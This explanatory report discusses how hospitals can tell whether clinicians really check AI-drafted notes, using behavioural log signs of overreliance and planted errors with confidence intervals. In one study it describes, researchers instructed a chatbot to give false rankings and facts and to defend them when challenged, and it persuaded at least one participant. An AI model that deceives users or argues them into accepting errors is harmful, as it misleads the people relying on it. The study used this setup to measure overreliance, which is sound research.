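Review time is most informative when it is very short. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 96 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it after ten seconds can't have read it all. Signing after three minutes doesn't prove that the doctor read it, because they may have been on the phone. Similarly, a record that someone opened a source link doesn't prove that they compared the source with the draft.

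Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for more detailed signs of overreliance. They recruited 77 people from two universities to do three kinds of task with a chatbot's help: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a 700-word article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, misstate 11 facts from the article, include 20 errors about the trip, and stand by its errors if challenged. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers then grouped similar stretches of behavior and compared them with how much of the false information ended up in people's answers.

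They found five signs:

- **Copying.** When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit them. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text afterwards.
- **Reading the task.** People with low overreliance often began by scrolling through the task without using the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
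- **Going back and forth.** In the ranking task, heavy reliers returned to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Rough navigation.** Heavy reliers scrolled quickly to prominent places on the page and pasted long blocks. Others placed the cursor precisely and corrected particular words.
- **Hesitating, then asking the chatbot.** Some heavy reliers paused, typed a question about the doubtful answer, and accepted the reply.

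The last sign is the most useful warning for designing a log, because a pause followed by a question looks like checking. These people did suspect something, but one participant who told the chatbot why they disagreed said "it convinced me". A log should therefore count a check only when the user opens something other than the AI output.

These signs are correlations from low-stakes tasks with a 15-minute limit, and the pattern of hesitation comes from only nine people. Someone may paste quickly because time is short. The researchers acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who is overrelying, so an employer shouldn't use the signs to accuse anyone.

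### Why few edits can mean two things

The share of text that people edit is easy to record but can easily mislead. If doctors change almost nothing, the drafts may be excellent or the doctors may not be reading them, as with the unedited notes in Hawaii.

Reports from users have the same weakness. Canvas Medical analyzed 107 comments that clinicians sent in over three months about its AI scribe, Hyperscribe. The share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes the drop to the company's repairs, and later versions did score better in separate tests, with a median of about 95%, up from 84%. But the comments alone can't show whether the scribe made fewer errors or its users noticed fewer.

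Planted errors can separate the two explanations, because the number of corrections depends on both how many errors there are and how many of them people catch:

Share of drafts with an error = share of drafts in which staff correct an error ÷ share of errors they catch

Suppose staff at each of three clinics correct a real error in 6% of drafts, and each clinic plants 20 errors. For simplicity, assume that no draft has more than one real error and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

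| | Planted errors caught | Estimated drafts with a real error | Signed notes with an error left in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Clinic B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10% | 4% |
| Clinic C | 6 of 20 (30%) | 20% | 14% |

The three clinics look identical in the editing logs, but Clinic C signs about twenty times as many faulty notes as Clinic A.

### How much 20 planted errors can tell

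Twenty is a small number, so these estimates are rough. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Clinic B, p is 0.6 and n is 20, so the interval for the share of errors its staff catch runs from roughly 39% to 78%. If they correct errors in 6% of drafts, the share of signed notes with an error left in could be anywhere from under 2% to over 9%. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

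A hospital needs to plant more errors to compare two designs than to measure one. If a new interface raised the share of planted errors that doctors caught from 60% to 80%, the hospital would need about 82 errors under each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This calculation is for independent errors, but some doctors read more carefully than others, so the hospital should spread the errors across many doctors and would probably need more than 82 per design.

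A clinic with 20 doctors who each write 20 notes a day could plant an error in one draft in 200, or two a day. It would collect 20 results in two weeks and could compare two designs in about four months. Each doctor would see a planted error only once every two weeks, so collecting 20 results for one doctor would take about ten months, and the estimate would still be imprecise. The method is therefore much better for comparing designs than for assessing individual doctors.

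European employers also have a legal reason to keep to that. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance as high-risk in its own right, except for systems that support workers in their tasks and flag possible problems only to the worker. A hospital could show each doctor her own missed errors privately and give managers only the totals for each design.
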